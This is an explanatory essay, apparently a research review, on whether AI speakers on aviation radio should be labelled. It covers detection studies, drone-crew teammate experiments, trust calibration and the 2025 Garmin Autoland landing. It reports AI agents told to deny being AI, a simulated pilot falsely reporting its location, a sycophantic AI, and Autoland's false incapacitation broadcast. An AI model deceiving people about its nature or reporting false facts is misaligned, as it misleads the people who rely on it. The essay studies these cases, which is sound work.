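Pilots also compete over some things, such as who lands first. At an airport without a tower, they settle this among themselves, and a pilot who hears "AI pilot" might cut in front, expecting the machine to give way. Human drivers are already more likely to refuse right of way to autonomous vehicles than to other human drivers, according to research cited by Wang and colleagues. A controller might also find it easier to send the AI aircraft around again than to annoy a human crew.

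If an AI cargo flight waits an extra five minutes because of its label, the operator pays for more fuel but nobody is in danger. Cutting in front of another aircraft on final approach or responding slowly to a correct warning is dangerous. An average "cooperation rate" would combine all three.

### An experiment that could settle it

The missing experiment would use trained pilots on a simulated radio frequency. All the other stations would speak in the same synthetic voice, so pilots couldn't tell by sound whether a person or an AI was running them. As in the 2019 experiment, the researchers would vary what they told pilots about a station independently of who or what was running it. They would describe some stations as human, some as AI, and some as AI run by a named operator.

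The pilots would need to face some situations where they share an aim with the other party and some where their aims compete. For example, a station might warn that a vehicle was on the runway, or two aircraft might reach an airport without a tower at the same moment, so that one had to give way. Some of the warnings should be wrong, because the label is useful if it makes pilots hesitate over a false warning. The researchers would measure how quickly pilots acted on correct calls, how many wrong ones they caught, and who gave way. They would also need to bring the pilots back for several sessions, since the initial bias against labelled bots can reverse with experience.

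A study of pilots would need about 800 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in cooperation from 56% to 49%, if each pilot made a single choice. Researchers are unlikely to find that many, so each pilot would have to make many choices under each label.

If labelled stations lost out only when aircraft were competing, aviation authorities could require the label and deal with queue-jumping through the right-of-way rules. If pilots were also slower to act on correct warnings from labelled stations, and remained slower after several sessions without catching more incorrect warnings, that would be a safety argument for leaving the label off urgent calls.

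## Does an AI label help people coordinate on a shared task?

A controller and a pilot who both want a safe landing can still coordinate badly, for example if one doesn't mention something the other needs to know. An AI label could improve coordination because people would know what kind of partner they have, or worsen it if they then told the AI less. The label would make little difference if people could recognise an AI without it. They mostly can't in text chat, but results from voice tests are much more mixed.

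### Spotting an AI in a group chat

Yan and colleagues gave groups of three, made up of people, AI agents or both, ten minutes to chat about a task. Some groups ranked items salvaged from a plane crash in the snow, some debated whether a self-driving car should sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians, and others plotted a film. The mixed groups included one or two AI agents with names like Kevin and Stuart. The researchers told these agents to write short, casual messages with occasional spelling mistakes and to deny being AI if anyone asked, with the suggested reply "lol, nope, just me here".

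Participants did little better than guessing at telling agents from humans, since they suspected humans nearly as often as agents. They scored 0.12 on a standard measure of discrimination, where zero means no ability to tell the two apart, and that score is not reliably above zero. People who knew more about AI did not do reliably better.

In groups with two humans and one agent, a statistical model picked out the agent from the messages 95% of the time, compared with a third of the time by guessing. The agents used a wider vocabulary than the humans and fewer small grammatical words such as "the" and "of". The model did just as well without timing information. Software might therefore catch an unannounced AI that people miss, although this model only had to recognise agents built from two sets of instructions.

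Unnoticed agents still affected their groups. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 905 participants in what appears to be the same experiment. Some agents had a supportive persona and others a contrarian one that challenged everyone else's proposals. People in groups with one contrarian agent felt less safe taking risks or raising problems than people in all-human groups, and independent raters scored their discussions lower. One supportive agent raised the discussion score. These effects remained after the researchers accounted for how well participants could spot the AI.

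Contradiction also had a benefit in the crash exercise, which has an expert answer. People who had worked with one contrarian agent improved their own rankings more than people from all-human groups did. *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) reports no such gain in creative work.

An AI dispatcher that questions doubtful instructions would need to catch errors without making crews reluctant to speak up. A paramedic who knew a challenge came from a machine might take it less personally, or might find it easier to ignore. We can't tell which from the experiment, because none of its agents were labelled.

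### Spotting an AI by voice

How well people detect synthetic voices depends on the test. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites one large experiment in which listeners detected about 73% of fake speech in English and Mandarin. In another, by Barrington and colleagues, people judging whether a voice was AI-generated were right about 60% of the time.

In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 people the openings of 16 scam calls, half of them synthetic. Listeners were right 37.5% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The scripts put the same "um"s and pauses into both kinds of recording, so listeners couldn't use hesitation to identify the human voices. But the study used only two human speakers and two synthetic voices, so one unusually stiff actor could have changed the result considerably.

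*Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested conversations instead of scripts. Volunteers recorded short dialogues with nine speech systems, and 397 online players listened and judged whether one of the speakers was human. The players accepted real English speakers as human 87% of the time, but no AI system more than 31% of the time. The content of the systems' replies was close to human standard, but their overly regular rhythm, misplaced stress and infrequent hesitations gave them away. These systems date from 2025, so newer ones may be harder to detect.

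A radio channel would probably hide many of these clues. Good radio speech is brief, even and free of "um"s, and the equipment distorts everyone's voice. Someone who can recognize an AI voice in casual conversation might not recognize it in "hold short runway two zero right". The players also knew to listen for machines, whereas a pilot is listening for a clearance. The players most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for the least familiar, so pilots who talk to AI speakers every day may get better at recognizing them.

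### Crews who thought their pilot was a computer

The experiments most like real crew work date from the 2010s, when researchers in Arizona had teams of three (a navigator, a pilot and a photographer) fly a simulated drone. The navigator told the pilot about the next target, the pilot and photographer agreed on a height and speed, and the photographer told the others when the picture was good. A typical mission had 11 or 12 targets and lasted up to 40 minutes.

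*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes an experiment that varied only how the pilot was labelled. All 20 crews communicated by text chat and had a human pilot in another room. The researchers told the navigator and photographer in ten crews that the pilot was a person working elsewhere, and told those in the other ten that it was a computer.

Crews with a "human" pilot scored 259 on average and crews with a "synthetic" one scored 256, a negligible difference on a scale where crews start at 1,000 and lose points for mistakes. People liked the "synthetic" pilot more and found the work less demanding by the last mission. Crews with the "synthetic" pilot also sent more suggestions (696 against 511), as if they thought a computer needed closer direction, but the overall difference was not statistically significant.

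Later analyses of the same experiment were less reassuring. *The Impact of Perceived Autonomous Agents on Dynamic Team Behaviors* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2018) reports that crews planned more and performed better if they believed the pilot was human. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019) specifies that they did better on a score that falls with every second a crew spends at a target and with every bad or missed photograph. The label may therefore have slowed crews a little at individual targets without affecting the mission as a whole, but a delay of a few seconds matters much more when a truck is crossing a runway.

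This is weak evidence of harm. With ten crews per group and many outcomes to compare, one or two differences could easily arise by chance. The label also may not have convinced everyone. When asked afterwards, 90% of the navigators and photographers with a "synthetic" pilot said they had at some point suspected that the pilot was human. The question may have prompted that answer, but if the doubts were real, a label that people fully believed might have had a larger effect.

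### A crew with a real synthetic pilot

*Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) compared three kinds of crew. The pilot was a computer model in ten crews, a human novice in ten, and in the other ten an experimenter who asked for and passed on information at the right moments. The table shows averages from the 2016 report by Cooke and colleagues. Higher is better in every row except the last.

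| | Synthetic pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Status updates within the crew | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Crews with the synthetic pilot did not differ significantly from the novice crews on team score, despite a 44-point gap, but they were slower at the targets. It is impossible to tell how much of that delay came from the label, because the pilot's behaviour had also changed.

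The synthetic pilot was also very limited by today's standards. The researchers gave crews a template for writing messages because ambiguous messages could confuse the model or make it malfunction. In four missions, it stopped interacting even when the crew's messages were clear, and the researchers had to estimate the missing scores. A current language model would handle ordinary chat much better.

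*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* reports that the synthetic pilot also could not identify what its teammates needed from it, or when, though it could identify what it needed from them. This weakness may be harder to fix. Good crews "push" information by volunteering it before anyone asks, but crews with the synthetic pilot relied more on "pulling" it by asking one another.

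A teammate's conduct can matter much more than its label. Crews with the expert pilot scored 149 points more than crews with a novice, whereas telling people that their pilot was a computer lowered their score by 3. Crews with the expert also dealt better with surprises, such as a new target in the middle of a mission. An AI that volunteered the right information at the right time might bring a similar benefit whether or not it identified itself as an AI.

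In a third experiment, an experimenter imitated the synthetic pilot while 20 crews dealt with failures over ten missions. Crews got better at coping with faulty displays, but dealt with fewer of the pilot's failures of understanding over time. They also did badly in a simulated cyber-attack, in which the pilot flew to a dangerous site while falsely reporting its location. These crews knew their pilot was supposed to be synthetic, so the label did not reliably help them catch its false reports. But the experiment had no unlabelled pilot for comparison, and crews without the label might have done even worse.

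### Working with newer AI teammates

Language models have made AI teammates far more capable since then. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent on ads for a think tank's report. The agent could chat, write and edit text, and choose or generate images in the same workspace as its partner. The researchers then ran the ads on X, where they received about five million impressions.

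Teams with an AI produced 50% more advertisements per worker and better text, while human pairs produced better images. Both kinds of team did about equally well overall in the field test. People with an AI partner also sent 56% more messages. A larger share were about the task, especially suggestions, instructions and plans, and fewer were about building rapport.

People who recognised that their partner was an AI focused their communication even more on the task. In teams with an AI, this style was associated with higher productivity and better work, while friendly conversation was associated with lower productivity and worse work. In human pairs, friendly conversation was associated with higher productivity. A label might therefore help people choose the right style. But the researchers did not randomly assign who recognised the AI, and people who gave more instructions may have noticed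 sooner that their partner was an AI.

Radio would benefit less from such a change because its messages are already almost entirely about the task. The benefit would probably be larger in an emergency service's chat channel, where colleagues might otherwise spend time reassuring an agent or softening a correction.

### How people talk to a machine

People also choose different words when they think their partner is a machine. In 2011 Holly Branigan and colleagues had participants take turns with a partner at naming pictures and picking out the ones the partner had named. A script supplied all the partner's responses, but the researchers told some participants that their partner was a person and others that it was a computer. Participants tended to reuse their partner's word for an object, which is known as alignment. They did so more when they thought the partner was a computer, and most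 when that computer seemed less capable.

An AI label could make radio communication clearer by encouraging people to use standard phrases. If a controller knows that the pilot reporting "holding short runway two zero right" is an AI, the controller may be more likely to answer "hold short" than "great, just sit tight there". Identifying the AI at first contact would encourage this before any misunderstanding occurs. This would be particularly useful for an AI that handles standard phrases well and slang badly.

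Adopting an AI's wording is less helpful when the wording is wrong. If the AI made up a name for a taxiway, a controller might repeat it to be understood, and a visiting pilot who overheard could look for a taxiway that doesn't exist. Controllers would need to keep using the official name even when the AI didn't.

People may also leave things out when they think they are writing or talking to an AI. In *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate*, Cooke and Myers (2013) reported an early impression from the drone experiment in which only the label changed, that crews seemed to ignore the supposed computer and to write to it tersely. The later count found no significant difference in the number of messages, so the difference may have been one of tone. But a controller who shortened "hold position, the truck ahead has a flat tyre" to "hold position" would deprive everyone else on the frequency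 of a useful warning.

Another possible drawback of an AI label is that people may speak more slowly when they hear it. Most people who have repeated an address to a car's navigation system have slowed down and separated the words. If a controller makes 40 four-second calls an hour to AI aircraft and takes a quarter longer over each, that adds 40 seconds an hour, twice the airtime 40 stations would need to say "AI" once on first contact. Slower speech could be worth the time if it prevented repeats, but not if the AI already understood normal speech well.

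How much people adapt should depend on what the system can do. The label "AI" alone may lead controllers to rely on their experience with other machines, such as phone menus that failed to understand them. With the label "Standard instructions only", they would know to avoid slang, and the label wouldn't imply that they also need to slow down.

### What other listeners can predict

People who only overhear a radio exchange may have to predict what the speakers will do. Suppose an AI pilot at an airport without a tower announces that it is turning towards the runway. A pilot following it has to guess whether the AI has noticed a slow glider ahead, and whether it will slow down or go around. Knowing that the speaker is an AI helps the following pilot only if they know how that kind of AI usually behaves.

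Without that knowledge, the label could make prediction harder. Demir and colleagues think that believing the pilot was synthetic made it harder for drone crews to plan and so to anticipate their teammates' needs. They recommend giving people experience of working with a synthetic agent. A training flight with the actual system would teach pilots more about how it behaves than repeated announcements would.

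Listeners can also learn about a speaker from how other people treat it. If a controller gives one aircraft short, slow instructions, nearby pilots may guess that it needs extra room, as they might with a student. The controller's manner then serves as an informal label, even for pilots who missed the announcement. But it can mislead them if the controller is slowing down out of habit for an AI that doesn't need it.

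An AI speaker may also affect how people communicate with each other. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* concludes that a single crew member, in this case the pilot, can change how the others communicate over time. If an AI pilot on a shared frequency gave information only when asked, human pilots might gradually volunteer less too. Identifying the pilot as an AI wouldn't prevent this, but it might help a controller work out why people were asking so many more questions.

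None of the experiments measured how well listeners predict an AI's next move from overheard messages. In the drone crews, senders chose who received each message, so a teammate could miss an exchange. Li and colleagues' players overheard whole conversations but only had to identify the speaker.

### A simulator trial with people listening in

None of these findings about AI labels, teamwork or speech comes from live radio or a working dispatch room. The drone crews were mostly students in a simulator, and the newer studies involved people chatting, making advertisements or judging recordings, so applying their results to controllers and pilots is extrapolation. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* likewise draws on drone research in discussing crews that operate ships from shore.

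Even the switch from typing to speech could change the results. In a separate comparison of 20 all-human drone crews, Cooke and colleagues found that recipients took 10.5 seconds on average to open a typed message, but heard speech immediately. With typing delays that long, it would be hard to detect a one-second hesitation over an AI's instruction, which could be dangerous on the radio.

A simulator trial of cooperation could also test coordination by putting a controller and two flight crews on the same frequency as a third aircraft. A human would fly the third aircraft in half the sessions and an AI in the other half, both using the same synthetic voice. With either pilot, the researchers would give the aircraft no label, the label "AI pilot", or the label "AI pilot, standard instructions only".

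The sessions would need some surprises, such as a vehicle breaking down on a taxiway, or the third aircraft reading back an instruction correctly and then stopping in the wrong place. The researchers would measure how quickly people reacted and how fast they spoke, and record which words they chose and how often they volunteered information.

To test prediction, the researchers could pause the simulation without warning and ask the crew that was only listening where the third aircraft would be in 30 seconds. They could then restart it and compare the answers with what happened. If they also ask who was flying, they should do so at the end and word the question neutrally, to avoid the problem with the drone crews' 90% figure.

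The trial would also need more crews than the drone experiments had. With ten crews per group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a very large difference, about 1.3 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation with the same probability would take about 64 crews per group. If each crew worked both with and without a label, about 34 crews might be enough to detect that smaller difference, assuming each crew's results in the two conditions were moderately correlated. But a crew that had heard "AI pilot" once might listen for AIs in every later session, so the unlabelled sessions would have to come first. Some crews would also have to work without the label throughout, to show how much people improve through practice alone.

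If the label "AI pilot" improved the listening crew's predictions, that would be a good reason to announce it to everyone on the frequency. If "standard instructions only" improved them and "AI pilot" did not, regulators should require the capability label instead. A label that helped only the controller could go on the controller's display.

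## Does an AI label lead people to trust the right amount?

A listener who can predict an AI speaker's next move still has to decide whether to believe what it says. Trust calibration is how closely people's reliance on a speaker matches its reliability at the task. Pilots can trust an excellent AI controller too little, by querying every instruction, or a poor one too much, by never querying any. An AI label could correct either mistake, but it could also just make people warier of everything the AI says, even when it is right.

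### More trust and better trust

Researchers often measure trust with a questionnaire, which can't show whether people trust the right amount. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that people may trust a system simply because it agrees with them. People may also rely on a system they distrust because they have no choice, as pilots often do on a tower frequency. Raees and Papangelis therefore look at behaviour, and consider reliance appropriate if people accept an AI's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

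In a typical experiment, people answer a question, see the AI's answer and then answer again. The informative cases are those where the person and the AI disagreed at first. For these cases, *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) measures how often people switched to the AI's answer when it was correct, and how often they kept their own correct answer when the AI was wrong.

Pilots usually have no answer of their own before the controller speaks, so these measures don't transfer directly to radio. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) avoids a similar problem by comparing people who saw the AI's advice with a control group who didn't, separately for correct and incorrect advice. On the radio, researchers could separately count how often listeners act on correct and incorrect calls without querying them.

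The table shows why both counts are necessary. In this invented example, a pilot hears 100 correct calls and 100 wrong ones from an AI controller.

| | Correct calls acted on | Wrong calls acted on | All calls acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 95 | 60 | 155 |
| A label that only makes the pilot warier | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| A label that improves calibration | 93 | 25 | 118 |

Both labels reduce reliance by a similar amount, and a questionnaire would probably show lower trust after either. But the first label leads people to stop relying on 15 correct calls and 15 wrong ones, while the second leads them to stop relying on 2 correct calls and 35 wrong ones.

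Another common test, according to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), is to make an AI more or less trustworthy and see whether people rely on it more or less. This reflects the idea that trust is appropriate only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. A pilot who trusts an AI because of its calm voice may trust it the right amount, but only by luck. The test can show that people prefer the better of two systems, but not that they can catch either system's mistakes.

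Few studies measure appropriate reliance well. Among 729 search results, Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured it objectively, 20 of which used novices. Attempts to improve it had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six. It would therefore be unwise to assume that a simple label will help.

### Four error rates

Suppose a channel carries 10,000 calls, half from humans and half from AI speakers, and that 9,000 of the calls are routine and 1,000 are unusual. The error rates below are invented.

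| | Human error rate | AI error rate | Rate a listener sees without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine calls | 1% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Unusual calls | 2% | 5% | 3.5% |

The AI makes a fifth as many errors as a human on routine calls but two and a half times as many on unusual ones. Without labels, listeners can learn that unusual calls are riskier, but not that most of the extra risk comes from the AI.

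Now suppose listeners have time to double-check 500 calls, and that double-checking a call always reveals any error in it. The 1,000 unusual calls contain 35 errors, 10 by humans and 25 by the AI. Without labels, the best listeners can do is check half of the unusual calls at random, which catches 17.5 errors on average. With labels, they can check all 500 of the AI's unusual calls and catch 25 errors.

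This works only if listeners know the AI's error rate for each kind of call. Suppose the operator truthfully tells them that its AI makes fewer mistakes than people do (an error rate of 0.68% over all calls, against 1.1% for humans). Listeners who know only this may check the humans' unusual calls instead and catch just 10 errors, fewer than they would have caught with no label.

The label doesn't help if the AI and the humans have the same error rates, because it then gives listeners no reason to check one call rather than another. If nobody knows the AI's error rates, listeners can only guess whether the label is a reason to check a call or to skip the check. The label also doesn't help if listeners have time to check every unusual call, since they will catch all 35 errors without it.

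An average error rate can also hide differences between AI speakers. If two companies each make half of the unusual AI calls, with error rates of 1% and 9%, the average is still 5%. A listener with time for 250 checks would catch an average of 12.5 errors by checking AI calls at random, but 22.5 by checking only calls from the company with the higher error rate. This is another reason to identify the operator. With a capability label such as "standard instructions only", listeners would also know which of the AI's calls to worry about.

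The example also assumes that listeners can recognise an unusual call. If the AI misunderstands an instruction that sounds ordinary to them, they won't know to check.

### The King Air that landed itself

On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, the cabin suddenly lost pressure as the plane climbed through 23,000 feet, and the pilots put on oxygen masks (AIN, *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation*). Garmin's emergency systems engaged automatically, and the pilots decided to leave them on. The Autoland system selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, flew the plane there and landed it safely.

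This was Autoland's first use in a real emergency. More than 2,500 aircraft now have the system, but as of October 2026 this was still its only recorded real-world activation (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*).

Autoland's speech is simpler than a language model's because it only fills in the blanks in scripted messages. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024) gives the wording of all five messages, which the table summarises. "Guard" is the emergency frequency, 121.5 MHz.

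| When Autoland sends it | Main frequency or Guard | Content |
|---|---|---|
| On activation | Main | Mayday, the aircraft's call sign, and the news that it "has activated an emergency automatic landing system" |
| After choosing an airport, and again on approach | Main | "Pilot incapacitation", the aircraft's position, the runway and the minutes to landing |
| After choosing an airport, and then at intervals | Guard | The airport and runway it is diverting to |
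| If it cannot find an airport | Both | "Pilot incapacitation", and that it is searching for a destination |
| After landing | Both | A warning that the aircraft is disabled on the runway |

After the first message, the aircraft flies straight ahead for 25 seconds so controllers can move other traffic out of the way, according to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*.

The first message is about as clear an announcement as any rule could require. The second, read out by a synthetic voice, also includes the words "Emergency Autoland". Anyone who heard these messages in full had little reason to think a human was speaking.

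But "pilot incapacitation" was false, according to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation. It said that both pilots stayed conscious, monitored the system and were ready to take over, and it blamed the reports of incapacitation entirely on Autoland's automated messages. The Denver-area fire service said that nobody needed treatment, according to *King Air autolands in Colorado*, published by AOPA, a US pilots' association.

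AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* reported the false radio statement as fact. The site later corrected the story in Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*.

### What the controller worked out

The tower controller told another pilot, "We've got a nordo King Air that's also experiencing an emergency". "Nordo" means "no radio", so the controller thought the crew could not talk to the tower. The controller later said that a computer was estimating the landing time and that people expected the aircraft to stop on the runway. Shortly before the landing, the controller called the King Air, "If you can hear me, any runway, cleared to land".

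Published accounts differ on what the controller had heard by then. AIN places the "nordo" remark after an Autoland message on the tower frequency announcing a landing in 19 minutes. AOPA places the remark first, at about 2:05 p.m., and the computer's voice about five minutes later.

AOPA's order is probably right, because AOPA took its times from a recording of the tower frequency, whereas AIN quotes the calls without times. A listener on an aircraft builders' forum, in DeltaRomeo's *Garmin Emergency Autoland IRL First Use Reported (all safe)*, also put an Autoland call at about 11 minutes and 49 seconds into the tower recording, which fits AOPA's account if the recording began at 2 p.m. No published report from the National Transportation Safety Board appears to settle the order. In Casey and Casey's *He Says, She Says*, Joe Casey, a pilot trainer, doubted that there would be an official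 investigation, though the FAA said it was investigating.

If AOPA is right, the controller was probably told by other controllers that the aircraft had no radio, and did not conclude it from hearing Autoland on the tower frequency. The FAA first said that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control before the landing, according to AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*.

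According to AOPA's times, the aircraft landed about 36 minutes after its 1:43 p.m. departure, only about nine minutes after the message that gave 19 minutes to landing. Either Autoland's estimate was roughly ten minutes too long or some of the published times are wrong. An error of that size in the estimate could matter to a controller deciding whether one more aircraft has time to land first.

### The pilots were on another frequency

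The pilots were conscious, but they were talking on Guard, so people listening to the tower didn't hear them. Ryan Barstad, a pilot who had just left the airport, told AIN that he heard Autoland's messages on Guard, and then a man who seemed to be speaking through an oxygen mask and said they had lost cabin pressure. Niles's *New Recordings Include King Air Autoland Pilot Transmissions* reports that another pilot, Max Trescott, recorded some of these calls.

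The crew apparently wanted to change frequency but could not. AvBrief's *So Who's Really in Charge Here?* reports that another pilot told them, "It's not going to let you switch unless you cancel the Autoland." AOPA found no voice from the aircraft on the tower frequency except the computer's.

Autoland therefore sent its mistaken account to the people managing the landing, but sent the pilots' own words to a different frequency. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's notice, Autoland pauses its messages when somebody on board presses the transmit button and waits at least 30 seconds after they finish. It then resumes the same script. Garmin designed the button for passengers, so a press doesn't prove that a pilot is awake, but a controller who heard the voice could have asked whether one was.

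Controllers also had little reason to find the silence suspicious. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland System* (2020) had warned them that an aircraft using the system might not answer, and its sample message included "pilot incapacitation". In Britain, the Civil Aviation Authority told air traffic staff to assume that any Autoland activation meant a medical emergency.

### What the label got right

"Emergency Autoland" was still a useful label, because regulators had published what the system cannot do. According to the FAA and the Civil Aviation Authority, it does not:

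- change its route when a controller tells it to
- see or avoid other aircraft, or respond to its own aircraft's collision-avoidance alerts
- detect people or vehicles on the runway
- go around if the runway is blocked
- leave the runway after landing.

Autoland may also land against the flow of traffic, and older versions may choose a closed runway. Its messages don't include this information, but a controller who has read the notices knows to clear the airspace and the runway rather than try to direct the aircraft. The Denver controller did much the same by offering "any runway", which was sensible because the aircraft would land on the runway it had chosen regardless of the tower's instructions.

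The label therefore helped people judge how the aircraft would behave, but not whether its statement about the pilots was true. People can know what kind of machine is speaking, and its limitations, without knowing which of its statements to doubt. Listeners would have needed a more specific warning that Autoland reports incapacitation whenever it is active, without confirming that the pilots are incapacitated.

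The mistake stems from the system's purpose. The Air Current reports that Garmin and the FAA certified Autoland on the assumption that the crew could no longer fly. On this flight, the system could detect that the cabin had lost pressure and that nobody had cancelled Autoland, but its script presented one possible explanation, that the crew could no longer fly, as fact. "Cabin pressure lost, Autoland not cancelled, pilot condition unknown" would have been accurate and still urgent. Phil Straub, the head of Garmin's aviation division, said the company was learning from the event.

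One argument for keeping the original wording is that pilots who are short of oxygen can feel fine and sound confident while making bad decisions, as readers of Niles's article pointed out. Controllers should probably prepare for the worst even if they hear a calm voice. Sending an unneeded ambulance is also much better than failing to send one for an unconscious crew. But the accurate wording would justify sending the ambulance too, and would give the controller a reason to keep trying to reach the pilots.

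The false statement caused no known injuries. Autoland would have needed a clear runway whatever its messages had said about the pilots, so the mistake doesn't fully explain the airport's closure. Deanna Casey, also a pilot trainer, thinks a crew who cancelled Autoland and made their own calls could have reduced the emergency response on the ground. The mistake could be more dangerous in a different emergency, because a controller who thinks the pilots are unconscious won't expect them to take over and turn.

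One landing is very weak evidence of how often Autoland fails. A single success is consistent with a failure rate as high as 95% at the usual 5% significance level. Garmin's tests are much better evidence of reliability, but a controller is unlikely to learn the system's error rates from experience soon.

### What the disclosure experiments measured

Most recent experiments on AI disclosure measure how much people trust, and few show whether they trust the right things. The best-known result comes from *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), which found that people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Trust still fell, though by less, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

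This finding is only about the level of trust. Whether the lower trust was deserved might depend on whether the AI made the work worse or better. According to *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026), Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to a belief that using AI is less legitimate. If so, the loss may have little to do with how often the AI is wrong. In an article published by the University of Arizona, they say they don't know whether the penalty will fade as AI becomes more common.

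Other experiments come closer to measuring belief in particular messages. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels made content seem less accurate but had little effect beyond that. This helps readers when the content is false and misleads them when it is true, so the average fall in belief does not show whether the label helped. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites research in which labels reduced belief in misleading posts, but the same labels might have reduced belief in accurate posts just as much.

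The news experiment described earlier also recorded source-checking, which is closer to what a pilot does when querying a call. But more checking helps only if people check where the errors are, as in the example with 500 checks.

Labels can also change what people say about an AI without changing how much it influences them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested this on 2,610 people, using an AI that tended to flatter them and agree with them. A basic AI disclosure had no detectable effect compared with no label. Stronger warnings, which described the flattery and its effects, slightly lowered people's trust in the AI but had little effect on how far they followed its advice. If pilots react the same way, they might tell researchers that the label "AI controller" made them more careful, but query no more calls than before.

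A false label may change people's opinion of advice more than a true one does. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) describes an experiment that gave people financial advice labeled with the correct source, the wrong source or no source. In what appears to be the same experiment, *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) found that correct labels added little to the effect of the advice's style, but that people rated the AI's advice noticeably higher when the label attributed it to an expert. This is a reason to worry about AI speakers with a human professional persona, though the researchers measured how good people thought the advice was, not whether those opinions were correct.

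*The Transparency Trap* (2026) has the same limitation. Participants read advice with various disclaimers, then rated their trust, how likely the information was to be correct, and how much the disclaimers had influenced them. Trust averaged 3.94 out of 5, but high ratings are a sign of overconfidence only if the advice deserved lower ones.

An experiment that did measure accuracy suggests that knowing a source is an AI does not protect people from its mistakes. In the second study in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), 812 people answered questions with or without access to AI advice. Those with access had to request the advice, so they knew it came from an AI. Access lowered the share of correct answers by about 18 percentage points and made people about 16 points less likely to withhold judgement. Higher stakes did not clearly change the loss of accuracy.

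On the radio, the equivalent of "I don't know" is "say again" or "confirm". If hearing an answer from a known AI makes people less willing to admit doubt, pilots might need both a label and training in when to query an AI. But the study had no group that received the same advice without knowing it came from an AI, so it can't show whether a label makes this problem better or worse.

### Counting queries and errors

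A useful experiment would vary the label and record whether people relied on correct calls but not on mistaken ones. The simulator trial of coordination could do this if the researchers planted errors in both routine and unusual calls, from both human and AI speakers. Every voice would again be synthetic.

The trial would need three groups of pilots. One would hear no labels, another would hear "AI" on first contact, and the third would hear "AI" after a briefing on the system's error rates for each kind of call. The trial would mainly measure how often each group queried correct calls and wrong ones. If "AI" alone made pilots query both more often by the same amount, the label would have made them warier but no better at finding mistakes. If only the third group improved, regulators would need to publish error rates before a label could do much good.

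The researchers could also count how many errors each group caught per 100 queries. With the invented error rates used earlier, pilots who queried unusual calls at random would catch 3.5 errors, and those who queried only the AI's unusual calls would catch 5. Pilots who knew only that the AI was better on average, and so queried the humans' unusual calls, would catch 2.

Errors are rare, so the trial would need many calls. Suppose pilots query half of the AI's wrong calls when the calls are unlabeled, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70% with a label. They would need about 93 wrong calls in each group. At an error rate of 5%, that means about 1,860 unusual AI calls per group, or 47 pilots handling 40 each. The trial would actually need more calls than this, because one pilot's decisions tend to be similar. Planting more errors would make the trial shorter, but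 pilots who hear a mistake every few minutes will check more than they would at work.

Some of the planted errors should resemble the one near Denver, where the aircraft did what its label implied but its message was wrong about the people on board. The researchers could have an AI report that a crew is unconscious while a crew member speaks on another frequency, then record whether the controller tries to reach the crew or only passes the report on.

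## Does an AI label put responsibility in the right place?

Even listeners who trust an AI speaker the right amount will sometimes act on its mistakes, and then somebody has to answer for the result. "Who was responsible?" can mean three different things:

- **Cause:** whose actions or omissions led to the error?
- **Blame:** whom do people hold at fault?
- **Liability:** who has to pay or face a penalty under the law?

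A software fault might cause an accident, newspapers might blame the pilot, and a court might make the airline pay. An AI label can't change the cause of an accident that has already happened, but it may affect whom people blame and, through juries, who pays.

### Two letters at the end of a phone call

The FAA rule that controllers end their phone calls with operating initials makes sense only for people. Suppose a tower controller asks another controller for permission to release a departure. The second controller answers "Approved, K R", and the caller finishes with "M T". The initials work because the facility's staff know who K R is, and that person can explain what they heard and face retraining or discipline if they got it wrong.

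An AI that ended its calls with "AI" or a version number wouldn't name anyone who could be held responsible. Every AI speaker would share the initials "AI", and software can't pay compensation or lose a licence.

The AI could give the initials of a human supervisor instead. This is reasonable if the supervisor listens to the calls and can step in. But a supervisor in charge of forty AI speakers would be made responsible for agreements they had never heard.

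A better substitute is probably a short code for each system, such as "X-ray Four". The code would take about as long to say as initials, and the facility's records would link it to the operator, the software version and the supervisor on duty. The FAA already has a similar rule that requires controllers to give the source of any operational information they relay.

### The nearest human

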